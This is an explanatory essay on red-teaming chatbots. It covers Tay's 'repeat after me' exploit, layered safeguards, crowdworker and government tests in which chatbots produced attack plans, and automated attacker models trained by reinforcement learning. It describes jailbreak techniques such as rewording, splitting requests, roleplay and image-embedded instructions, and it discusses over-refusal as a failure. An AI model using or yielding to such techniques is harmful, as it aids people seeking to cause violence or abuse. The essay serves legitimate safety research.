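# Red-teaming chatbots for harmful output, and whether hardening against one abuse leaves others open

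## What red teaming is and how a chatbot is kept from harmful output

Red teaming a chatbot means trying to make it fail, for instance by getting it to write hate speech or instructions for a weapon, so that its developer can find and fix the weakness. Companies, governments and independent researchers do this. The fix, or hardening, may be further training, a filter, or a limit on who can use the system. Microsoft went through an early version of this process in 2016 with Tay, a chatbot it had to withdraw within a day of its release.

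Microsoft released Tay on Twitter and two messaging services on March 23, 2016, as an experiment in "conversational understanding". The bot wrote in the style of a teenage girl, for an audience of 18- to 24-year-old Americans. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, wrote afterwards that the company had put in "a lot of filtering", run extensive user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot under a variety of conditions, as Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky report in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017). Microsoft also had reason to be optimistic because a similar bot it had made, XiaoIce, had some 40 million users in China.

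A few hours after Microsoft launched its chatbot Tay, a post on the message board 4chan linked to Tay's account and urged readers to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). Tay had a function that repeated whatever a user typed after the words "repeat after me", and the attackers used it to put their own slogans in the bot's feed. Tay posted more than 95,000 tweets in 16 hours, many of them abusive. Microsoft took it offline that Thursday. The next day the company said, in a statement that CNNMoney quoted, that it "had prepared for many types of abuses of the system" but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

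Developers of far more capable chatbots still face the problem described in that sentence. When they block one way of abusing a system, it is unclear how much this protects against abuses that nobody on the team thought of. It is also unclear how much it protects against other kinds of harm, or in ordinary conversations where nobody is attacking the system. Every safeguard also makes the chatbot refuse some harmless requests.

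Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, listed the obvious fixes for Tay in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky*: a list of terms to avoid, a ban on learning from any single user, a ban on public statements built from newly learned material, and a human moderator. Hammond called these fine engineering but thought none of them addressed the root problem, that Tay "simply had no idea what it was saying". A list of banned slurs, for instance, doesn't block an insult made of ordinary words.

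### How a language model produces text

Today's chatbots run on language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called "weights". It takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text until the answer is complete. For example, the model assigns nearly all of the probability to "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but spreads it over many names after "My favourite city is".

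The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, with each token's probability depending on everything before it:

P(answer | conversation) = P(t₁ | conversation) × P(t₂ | conversation, t₁) × P(t₃ | conversation, t₁, t₂) × …

A chatbot generates a refusal the same way it generates any other answer. Training can make "I can't help with that" very likely after a harmful request, but a harmful answer usually keeps some probability, and rewording the request changes the probabilities. The chatbot may also choose each token partly at random, so the same request may get a refusal on the first try and a harmful answer on the tenth.

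The weights come from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the first stage, pre-training, in which developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples from across the internet. The result is a "base model", which will continue almost any text in the same style. Data on that scale includes extremist forums as well as encyclopaedias, and a model trained on both can write like either. Removing the forums would solve only part of the problem, because much dangerous output draws on knowledge that also has harmless uses. Writing malware takes the same skills as writing other software, and a model needs some grasp of what hate speech is to help a moderator recognise it.

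During use, the weights normally stay as they are, and this is where the comparison with Tay starts to give way. Miller and colleagues class Tay as "learning software", their term for any program that changes itself in response to its interactions, and contrast it with conventional software, whose code no longer changes once the developer releases it. Developers of learning software cannot be confident of how it will behave, they argue, and so should expect surprises and keep a close watch from the first hour. Most later chatbots are nearer to the conventional kind. Abuse that a user types into one of them can affect the rest of that conversation, since the model takes the earlier messages as part of its input, but it does not alter the model that everyone else gets. (It can come back by a slower road. Developers update their models after release and may use feedback from users to do it,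 and some products store notes about a user between conversations.)

It is uncertain how much Tay learned. Hammond thought "learning" was a poor word for recording, slicing and reassembling other people's sentences. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reported, from a search through the bot's tweets, that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had dictated. So Tay is a useful precedent for current systems as a case of a team preparing for many abuses and missing one, but a poor precedent for one user's abuse spreading to the next user's conversation.

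### Where the safeguards sit

A developer can act against harmful output at several stages, beginning with the training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a recent language model, describes automated filtering that removed sexual material and sensitive personal details from the pre-training corpus. The developers also removed duplicate passages, which a model might otherwise memorise. They left detection tailored to individual harms for future work, so the filtering is fairly coarse and would leave a good deal of hateful or dangerous text in place.

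Refusal training comes after pre-training and teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Developers show the model example conversations in which the right reply is to decline (supervised fine-tuning), or they let it produce replies, then reward the good ones and penalise the bad ones (reinforcement learning). Beam's developers trained one copy of the model on data about the principles it should follow and another for general capability, then used both as teachers for the final model, a technique known as distillation. All these methods change the model's weights, which shifts the probabilities of its possible replies.

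The system prompt is much easier to change, and the operator, the company running the chatbot, can rewrite it in minutes. It consists of standing instructions placed before the user's first message, such as to discuss only banking or to give no medical dosages. But the model receives these instructions as text in the same stream as the user's messages, and their effect depends on how well training has taught the model to give the operator's instructions priority.

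A filter is a classifier, separate from the chatbot's model, that reads the user's input, the model's output or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several classifiers at once on the company's chatbot, each detecting a particular kind of harm. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can also add instructions to the system prompt in the middle of the conversation to steer the reply. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the reply altogether. Anthropic says the classifiers must handle trillions of tokens while limiting both the computing power they use and their interference with harmless use.

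The last set of measures applies to accounts rather than individual messages. Anthropic warns users who repeatedly break its rules and closes accounts in severe cases. It also looks for patterns across many conversations, because some abuse can't be seen in a single one. For example, ten thousand political posts from a cluster of accounts may be an influence operation, even if each post is unremarkable on its own.

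These layers are now standard enough that regulators list them. According to the *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to put safety mitigations in place. The code's examples include filtering training data, filtering inputs and outputs, fine-tuning a model to refuse, and staged access, in which vetted users get the system before the public does.

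Each safeguard protects only the channel it is applied to. Microsoft had cleaned and filtered the public data it used to build Tay, but CNNMoney pointed out that the same filtering did not seem to apply to what the bot later picked up from users. The usual answer is to layer several safeguards, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "defence-in-depth" and recommends for all systems. Suppose refusal training misses one attack in ten and a filter also misses one in ten. Together they miss one in a hundred if their mistakes are independent. If a disguise that gets a request past the model also tends to get it past the filter, the combined rate could be as high as one in ten. Experiments are needed to find out how often real safeguards miss the same attacks.

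Some layers of protection also disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machine without the developer's filter, system prompt or account rules. Only the effects of data filtering and refusal training remain in the weights, and further training can undo much of that too.

### Where red teaming comes from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red teaming" to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) instead links the colour to the Soviet Union, and credits the term to the United States military, which assigned some of its own people to play the enemy in exercises. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024)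 dates the formal American usage to as early as the 1960s. In the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams to attack classified computer systems, and from there the practice spread through commercial computer security.

The 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* recommended red teaming for AI. It focused mainly on cyberattacks and inputs crafted to fool machine-learning systems, but said wider use would also be beneficial. The term means something slightly different for chatbots. A security red team tries to break into a system, while a chatbot's red team mostly looks for jailbreaks, which are inputs or conversations that get the chatbot to give an answer its safeguards are meant to prevent. Broad types of jailbreak include rewording a request and splitting it into innocent-looking steps.

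Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming began as an exercise in questioning a plan's assumptions, and that AI companies have narrowed it to hunting for flaws in a finished model. Tay lends their complaint some support. Testers who sent the finished bot many rude messages might have found the repeat function, but the larger mistake was to let a bot learn language from strangers on Twitter and publish the results unsupervised. A team could have challenged that plan before anyone wrote the code. Majumdar and colleagues also ask organisations to check that each fix has not introduced a new problem, because they consider red teaming without that check only a performance.

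### What counts as harm

Gillespie and colleagues observe that the categories of harm red teams look for closely resemble the ones social media companies drew up for moderating posts. These include hate speech, harassment, discrimination, sexual content, child abuse, graphic violence, self-harm, terrorism, human trafficking and misinformation. Chatbot developers have added categories that mattered less to social media platforms, chiefly help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

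The items on such a list cause harm in different ways. With hate speech, the text itself does the damage, and readers can judge it on sight, though they don't always agree. The danger of weapons instructions depends on whether they work and on what the reader could have found elsewhere, so a confident answer full of chemical errors looks like a failure of the safeguards but may endanger no one. Whether an answer about self-harm is harmful depends on who is asking. Developers mostly decide for themselves what counts as harmful, and Gillespie and colleagues note that the companies seldom explain how they decide, or whether their teams are the right people to do so.

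### Three ways to fail

The most familiar failure is harmful output under attack, in which someone deliberately gets the chatbot to produce something vile or dangerous. The slogans Tay repeated are an example, as is every jailbreak.

A chatbot can also produce harmful output that nobody sought. During an unremarkable exchange, a user asked Tay whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and the bot replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". This example is not entirely clear-cut, because other people had spent the day feeding Tay similar material. Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, widely known as "Sydney", provides better ones.

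Over-refusal is the opposite failure, in which the chatbot declines or blocks a harmless request. Zo, Microsoft's replacement for Tay, would break off conversations about politics or religion no matter what the user said.

A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. A chatbot that answered every message with an apology would resist every attack but be useless. A low rate of successful attacks also doesn't establish how a chatbot behaves in unscripted use, because attack tests measure how often a tester with a harmful goal achieves it, and most users have no such goal. The different failures overlap most in conversations about self-harm. Someone in distress who brings it up is hardly an attacker. Encouragement would be disastrous, but a flat refusal to talk can also be a bad response. Anthropic says it worked with ThroughLine, an organisation that specialises in online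 crisis support, partly so that its model would not simply refuse to engage.

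## Testing by people

The most direct way to find a chatbot's failures is to ask people to cause them. The developer chooses which harms to look for, recruits testers, gives them instructions and access to the chatbot, scores their conversations with it and acts on the results. The developer's choices of harms, testers, instructions and access rule out much of what the testers might have found.

### How an exercise runs

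Microsoft has had a red team for AI since 2018. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that the team starts from the damage a product could do and works backwards to the ways someone might cause it. The same model can do more harm summarising patient records than helping with short stories, and a small model that knows little chemistry may not need a test for weapons advice. The team also decides whom to imitate, such as a scammer or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident.

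*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* lists planning questions about details that are easy to leave vague, such as which version of the model the testers will attack, which safeguards are already in place, and how much risk the developer will accept. The developer has to set that limit on risk before the test, because otherwise it can call almost any result acceptable afterwards.

Human testers are usually either specialists or a crowd. Specialists in fields such as medicine, law or national security may get months to test a model, and they can judge whether a dangerous-sounding answer would work. Crowd testers come from paid-task websites or live events such as the hacker conference DEF CON, and typically get 30 to 50 minutes per task. In that time they tend to look for harms that are easy to produce, so harder ones may go untested. Most testers can only send the model messages and read its replies.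 Some specialists also get a version without safeguards, which lets them see what the model could do if every protection failed.

Specific instructions steer testers towards problems the developer already has in mind. With vague instructions, testers can find problems the developer didn't expect, but they may also produce many failures that have little to do with how people use the product.

### 38,961 attacks on early chatbots

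Anthropic published an unusually full account of one such exercise in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The researchers recruited 324 American crowdworkers, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and asked them to get an AI assistant "to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The workers picked their own topics, wrote a short description of each plan before starting, and held conversations that mostly lasted one to four turns. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined.

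After each message the assistant offered two replies, and the worker chose the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances per turn to catch a bad reply, which helps because the model chooses its words partly at random. It also gave the researchers thousands of pairs of replies with the worse one marked. They used pairs from attacks on one of the models to train a "preference model", a second model that gives any reply a harmlessness score, where lower means more harmful. An attack's score was that of the assistant's worst reply in the conversation:

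attack score = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

where sᵢ is the score of the assistant's i-th reply. Workers also rated their own success from 0 to 4 at the end of each conversation, without knowing which model they had been talking to.

There were twelve models in all: three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion weights, and four kinds of safety treatment at each size.

| Treatment | How it works | Resistance to attack |
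|---|---|---|
| Plain | One sample conversation shows the model how to behave as an assistant | Low, with no clear change as the model grows |
| Prompted | Fourteen sample conversations show helpful, honest and harmless behaviour | About the same as plain |
| Rejection sampling | The prompted model writes 16 replies, and the preference model picks the two least harmful | Highest overall, with no clear change as the model grows |
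| Reinforcement learning | Training rewards the model for replies that the preference model scores well | Rises as the model grows, and matches rejection sampling at the largest size |

The finding about reinforcement learning suggests refusal training works better on bigger models, but it is based on the preference model's scores, and the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The training had also taught the models to score well with that same preference model, so some of the improvement in scores is to be expected.

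From reading the conversations, Ganguli and colleagues thought that the models using rejection sampling tended to be harmless by being evasive. The test had no matching set of harmless requests, so it could not measure how much less helpful the evasiveness made the models.

Workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful, although independent reviewers often disagreed about which attacks had worked. Among the most common kinds of attack, attempts to get help with non-violent wrongdoing, such as lying or cheating, succeeded more often than attempts to elicit hate speech or incitement to violence. The researchers suggest that attacks involving non-violent wrongdoing may be subtler.

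The dataset of nearly 39,000 attempts lacked some types of attack. The researchers found none that asked for a malicious program, even though the models had learned from a good deal of computer code. The dataset also contained no "roleplay attacks", in which the user asks the model to play a malevolent character, but Anthropic's own staff had found informally that these worked on the reinforcement-learning model.

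The attackers themselves are part of the explanation. About 50 people produced about 80% of the attacks. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some reused one insulting template with a different target each time. Of the 115 workers who answered a demographic survey, none reported being under 25, the age group for which Microsoft had built Tay. The researchers also didn't know whether the workers had the expertise to judge an answer about explosives or drugs.

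Anthropic used the preference model trained on the workers' choices in both of the stronger treatments, and released the attacks for other researchers to study. It estimated that the crowdworkers' pay alone came to at least $60,000, and that the full cost, including engineering and computing, was at least ten times that.

### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

By October 2024 Microsoft's team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Researchers have devised attacks that calculate the most effective input from a model's internals, but these take a lot of computing and usually need full access to the model. Drawing on this work, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often work as well or better, and that real attackers tend to prefer them. In one operation, a model that reads both text and images usually refused illegal requests typed as text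 but often complied when the testers put the instructions in an image. Its refusal training had evidently not carried over from text to images.

In another case, safety training did transfer between languages. Microsoft had given its Phi-3.5 models safety training only in English, but when the team tested them in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over "surprisingly well". The team cautions that languages with less training text may be different. Chinese, Spanish and Dutch are well represented online, so this was probably not the hardest test. The team also found that larger models in the earlier Phi-3 series generally followed instructions better, which makes them more useful but may also make them easier to jailbreak. This is a reason to doubt that Anthropic's 2022 result means bigger models are safer in general.

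Microsoft uses its open-source tool, PyRIT, to generate variations on an attack and score the replies, because testing everything by hand became impractical. The team still relies on people for several jobs. A language model can judge whether a reply contains hate speech, but it is less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, so the team brings in specialists for those subjects. People also have to work out what counts as harm in different cultures. In some operations, testers play users in distress, such as someone who has lost a loved one or someone who talks of self-harm. When the team published its lessons, it was still working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for these conversations.

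Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is "probably worse" when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts the same words, and they complain that most safety research covers only attacks.

Testers don't expect to make a chatbot completely safe. Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through "break-fix cycles", in which testers repeatedly attacked the models and developers repaired them. The aim is to make a successful attack take more effort than it is worth. For the same reason, the UK AI Security Institute counts the hours experts need to find a jailbreak.

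### A covert test by the US government

Outsiders can test a chatbot in the form the public uses, with all its safeguards running. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for the US Congress, did this in spring 2026. Its investigators posed as ordinary users, according to *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026).

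GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most popular platforms according to usage statistics. GAO randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios it had chosen with experts: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, or an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. All four produced a plan that GAO judged feasible, including a method and specific targets, and each took less than 12 hours.

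On every platform, GAO's prompts triggered some safeguard response, such as a refusal, the removal of information or the suspension of an account, but the investigators then got round the safeguards with what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". This is more worrying than success with a new technique would have been, because developers have had time to harden their systems against common ones.

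To find out whether the plans would work, GAO did its own research, carried out surveillance and interviewed experts, who also advised on which parts it could safely check. One expert was a bomb squad commander at a big-city fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). These checks provide stronger evidence of danger than most red-team exercises, since a crowdworker usually can't tell whether a confident answer about explosives is right.

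GAO ran the test only once per platform, so the results give no failure rate. Four single runs split between two scenarios also could not have ranked the companies, even if GAO had disclosed which platform produced which plan. It withheld this, along with details that could help an attacker. In the public summary of *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO concedes that "the information wasn't new", but says the chatbots assembled it into a viable plan within hours rather than weeks or months. That may matter a great deal if the difficulty of assembling the information is what stops most would-be attackers. But GAO describes no comparison group that planned without a chatbot, so "weeks or months" looks like an estimate rather than a measurement.

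GAO finished its report in October 2026 and released it on November 18. ABC News reported that all four companies told GAO they had improved their models and safeguards since the test.

### Ten chatbots and a simulated teenager

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN ran a test closer to how an unsophisticated user might behave. In November and December 2025, their researchers posed as 13-year-old boys on ten chatbots. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* lists the chatbots as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. The researchers used one account in the United States and one in Ireland, and ran 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and bombings at places of worship. They collected 720 responses, according to IBTimes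 UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*.

Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* describes testers who posed as users and openly signalled an interest in violence, in conversations that went on to targets and weapons. Many questions about possible targets are innocent by themselves. Someone who asks where a politician's office is may want to post a letter. The chatbot has to connect the question with what the user said earlier, and a filter that read only the latest message would have little evidence of the user's intent.

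On average, the chatbots enabled violence about three-quarters of the time and discouraged it in 12% of cases, according to Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. Eight of the ten were generally willing to help the supposed attackers. Claude and My AI refused most of the time, and Engadget reports that only Claude "reliably discouraged" them. CCDH called Character.AI "uniquely unsafe" because it encouraged violence and made suggestions of its own, as quoted in Ars Technica's *"Use a gun" or "beat the crap out of him"* (2026). Several companies said they had improved safety after the tests.

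Gizmodo called the findings eyebrow-raising but limited in "scope and statistical rigor". CCDH, which campaigns for tighter rules on the companies it was testing, chose the scenarios. The percentages describe 18 scripted situations and don't measure how often real teenagers get this kind of help. Still, these limits don't easily explain the differences between chatbots facing the same scenarios.

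CCDH's petition *AI companies must stop putting people at risk* goes further and states that the safeguards to stop such help "already exist". Claude's result gives this some support, at least for a user who makes no effort to hide his intentions. But a few months later, GAO extracted attack plans from Claude and three other platforms. The model may have changed in between, and GAO's investigators were working hard to get round the safeguards, while CCDH's testers were posing as a child who talked openly.

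### Does red teaming reveal or reassure?

People outside the companies ran both of these tests, but most red teaming happens inside the companies or at their invitation. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Michael Feffer and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University ask how much the public can learn from it. They examined six exercises, five on models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and one at DEF CON, and surveyed 104 research papers. They conclude that pointing to red teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater", a visible precaution that makes people feel safer without doing much to protect them.

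Feffer and his colleagues first object that red teaming is poorly defined. A 2023 White House executive order mentioned it eight times but didn't specify which flaws testers should look for, who should do the testing or how they should report the results. The six exercises differed on all three points. Only half led to the publication of specific examples of harmful output, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed what the testers found. All six turned up problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. The researchers see a conflict of interest, since a company's own testers may never recommend blocking a release. Outside testers might recommend it, but they usually have no power to enforce it.

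No release was stopped, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there were only six cases and a developer that repairs a flaw may have no need to cancel the product. The critics also relied on public documents and accept that companies may do more in private. They concede that in all six exercises, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

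Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote their lessons partly in reply to such scepticism. They argue that red teaming is meant to find harms that benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) don't yet cover, not to measure safety. Benchmarks let people compare many models on harms that are already understood, and a red team's discoveries can become the next benchmark. In their view, it is unfair to blame red teaming for failing to guarantee safety, since no method can.

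That is a good defence of red teaming, but accepting it means accepting much of what the critics say about how companies and governments use the practice. If red teaming is a search, we learn little about what it missed from knowing that a company has red-teamed its chatbot. Microsoft's own account doesn't entirely answer the complaint about follow-up either. Its red team identifies risks and leaves the repairs to the teams that build the products. Only one of the account's five case studies, about an outdated video-processing component, describes the fix.

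The critics want developers to report at least what resources the exercise used, whether it met goals set in advance, what the developer did about the findings and what other tests it ran. Two years earlier, Ganguli and colleagues had asked for shared norms on disclosure, noting that most organisations have strong reasons to keep such results private. Some of those reasons are legitimate, such as preventing misuse. GAO published its conclusions but redacted details of its results for that reason, and a company that knows of a working jailbreak faces the same dilemma.

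### The testers' welfare and legal position

Red teamers produce and read material that other people would rather avoid. Anthropic consulted specialists in online safety before its 2022 exercise and adopted several of their suggestions. The instructions warned workers about what they might see, let them avoid any topic and encouraged breaks. A smaller group read and rated other people's attacks, which Anthropic considered potentially the riskier task. These reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it, and they shared a chat channel with the researchers. They were paid by the hour, at least $20, because quotas can add to the stress.

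Anthropic also asked the reviewers how the work made them feel, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was 0.31 for "upset" and 1.73 for "attentive", and several said they enjoyed it. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is thin because it comes from 49 responses by 15 people to an optional survey run by the company that paid them. The survey also can't show the effects of doing such work for years. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that testers may see a disproportionate amount of disturbing material, and say testers need mental health support and ways to disengage.

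Outside testers also risk breaking a company's terms of use. In 2023 researchers found that certain inputs could make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data. They told OpenAI and published 90 days later. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* recounts that OpenAI then made the attack less likely to succeed, but also changed its terms of use to forbid it. An independent researcher checking whether the fix worked would now have to break those terms.

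Criminal law restricts testing for sexual images of children. Many countries make it a crime to create or possess such images, in some cases including computer-generated ones, and a tester's good intentions may be no defence. Most people therefore cannot legally use the usual red-teaming method, which is to keep trying until the system produces the forbidden output. A team can check whether a filter blocks the request before the system generates anything, or whether a text-only model declines to help. But if an image generator's safeguard fails during the test, the tester may end up possessing an illegal image.

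## Testing by attacking models

A language model can write test messages much faster than a person can, so developers also use one model to attack another. Most automated red teaming repeats the same loop:

1. An attacker model writes a message meant to provoke a harmful answer.
2. The target, which is the chatbot under test, answers it.
3. A judge, usually a classifier or another language model, scores how harmful the answer is.
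4. The software uses the score to improve the attacker's next attempts.

For the last step, the software can steer the attacker by adding its most successful messages to its instructions as examples. It can also use the scores to train the attacker with reinforcement learning. A simple reward for an attack is:

reward = harm(answer) + λ × novelty(attack)

Here harm is the judge's score, novelty is how much the attack differs from earlier ones, and λ sets the weight given to novelty. The first systems had no novelty term, and their attackers soon began to repeat the same attacks.

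### Half a million questions

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) quotes Microsoft's admission of a "critical oversight" with Tay and proposes using language models to find such oversights before release. The researchers tested a DeepMind chatbot made from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. They also used Gopher to generate the attacks, by having it continue a list of questions to ask someone. They trained a smaller version of Gopher to recognise offensive replies and used it to judge the chatbot's answers.

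The attacker wrote half a million different questions, and 3.7% of them, or 18,444, got an offensive reply. Few of the questions were offensive themselves, so an ordinary user could easily run into similar failures. In one exchange, the attacker asked for two things the chatbot loved about the user, and the reply included that the user wasn't an idiot, "unlike some humans". Collecting thousands of failures also helped the researchers trace causes. For instance, one joke about dyslexic people appeared 546 times in Gopher's training text, so a developer could remove it before training the next model.

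Reinforcement learning then raised the share of offensive replies to over 40%. But 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", typically asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The attacking model was repeatedly exploiting one weakness. Fixing it would sharply reduce the 40% figure, but the developer would still know little about the chatbot's other weaknesses.

### Why the attacks become alike

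When an attack succeeds, reinforcement learning makes the attacker model more likely to repeat it, which earns more reward and reinforces the attack further. If the reward depends only on harm, the attacker gets no extra reward for finding a second weakness. Perez and colleagues limited this repetition by penalizing the attacker for drifting from the original model. A stronger penalty kept the questions more varied but made them less effective.

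Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, rewarded novelty directly. They measured it by how few word sequences an attack shared with earlier attacks and by how much its meaning differed from theirs. If the weight on novelty, λ, is 0.5, an attack that scores 0.9 for harm but repeats an old one earns a reward of 0.9. A new attack that scores 0.6 for harm and 0.8 for novelty earns 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.0, so training favours it. The researchers also penalised unnatural text, because a classifier can wrongly give nonsense a high score.

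With this reward, a very small attacker of 137 million weights found 196 messages that drew "toxic" replies from a Llama 2 chatbot. Its developer, Meta, had reported no toxic replies on a standard test. Some of the replies to the attacker were strange and unhelpful, but few people would call them toxic. The judge gave a 94% probability of toxicity to one that told the user that becoming a doctor was unrealistic because the user was a language model, and 51% to one that denied that college football was a real activity. MIT's *A faster, better way to prevent an AI chatbot from giving toxic responses* (2024) reports that the technique outperformed human testers, but the paper's main comparisons are with other automated methods.

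Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI split red-teaming into two steps in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024). First, a language model wrote thousands of specific goals, each with a yes-or-no question for judging whether an answer achieved it. Then the researchers trained an attacker to pursue those goals. It made several attempts at each goal and received a higher reward when the style differed from that of its earlier attempts. The researchers removed the part of the similarity measure that reflected the goal, so that a change of topic wouldn't count as a change of style. They also multiplied the parts of the reward instead of adding them, so that the attacker couldn't make up for a failed attack by being original.

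They tested several methods against GPT-4 Turbo. In this table, higher numbers for variety mean that the attacks were less alike:

| Method | Success rate | Variety of attacks | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a model for attacks, with no reinforcement learning | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward harm only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Reward harm and curiosity | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Generated goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
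| Generated goals, several attempts, reward for new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The generated goals look like a good compromise when success means, as it does here, any answer that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether answers achieved the particular goal, the success rate was 15% for the attacker trained on single attempts and 3% for those trained on several. The attackers had mostly learned to provoke whatever the classifier would flag and ignored their instructions. The variety scores are doubtful too, because the curiosity method's attacks looked "fairly uniform to the human eye" even though it scored four times as high as rewarding harm alone.

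### Goals in plain language

If an attacker model can follow a written goal, a developer who learns of a new kind of abuse can test for it without training another attacker. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker built at NVIDIA that takes a goal as a plain-language description. From this description, a large model writes specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and a rubric for the judge. The researchers used these to train an 8-billion-parameter attacker on 15 goals, mostly involving insults, threats, slurs and sexual content.

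On those goals, its success rate was 85%, up from 33.89% before training. They then tried six goals it had not trained on, all involving computer code, such as getting the target to write malware or import software packages that don't exist. Its success rate on these was 29.35%, up from 20.87% before training. So some skill carried over to the new goals, but the improvement was much smaller.

The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because a language model with a rubric scored the familiar goals, while programs that search for set patterns scored the new ones. On some of the new goals, every attacker scored zero because the large model had rewritten the goal so much that the program's patterns no longer matched it. False alarms are also possible. In an earlier experiment, the malware detector only checked for code in the answer, so it counted one attack as a success when the attacker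 asked for a simple network-monitoring script and got an ordinary one, with a warning to obtain permission before using it.

### Training attacker and defender together

All of these attackers trained against a target that stayed the same. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained both sides at Microsoft with a method they call AdvGRPO. It builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at one task. The attacker writes a group of attacks with the same goal, the judge gives each a reward r, and the software calculates:

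advantage of an attack = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 attacks out of 16 succeed and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from them. The researchers therefore trained the attacker alone first. Otherwise, the defender would have won nearly every time, and neither side would have improved much.

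Their best attacker, a model with 14 billion weights, could send up to five messages and read each reply before writing the next. Against GPT-4.1, the model it had trained against, it succeeded on 90% and 91% of the goals in two standard collections. It also succeeded on 82% to 93% against three models it had not trained against (Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B), so it had clearly learned more than the quirks of one target. All three are small, however, so this is weak evidence about the strongest chatbots of late 2026. Removing a model's refusals doesn't make it attack this well, since "uncensored" models given the same task against GPT-4.1 succeeded only 11% to 55% of the time.

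The researchers then trained attacker and defender in turns. The defender earned rewards for safe answers to attacks and for helpful answers to harmless requests, so it couldn't do well by refusing everything. They compared the original defender, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, with versions trained against a smaller and a larger attacker:

| Test | Original | After the 7-billion attacker | After the 14-billion attacker |
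|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench: attacks that succeed | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak: attacks that succeed | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| DAN, a set of jailbreaks already in circulation: attacks that succeed | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| WildGuardTest: attacks that succeed | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| WildJailbreak: harmless requests not refused | 99.2% | 95.6% | 88.8% |
| XSTest: harmless requests not refused | 95.6% | 95.6% | 93.6% |

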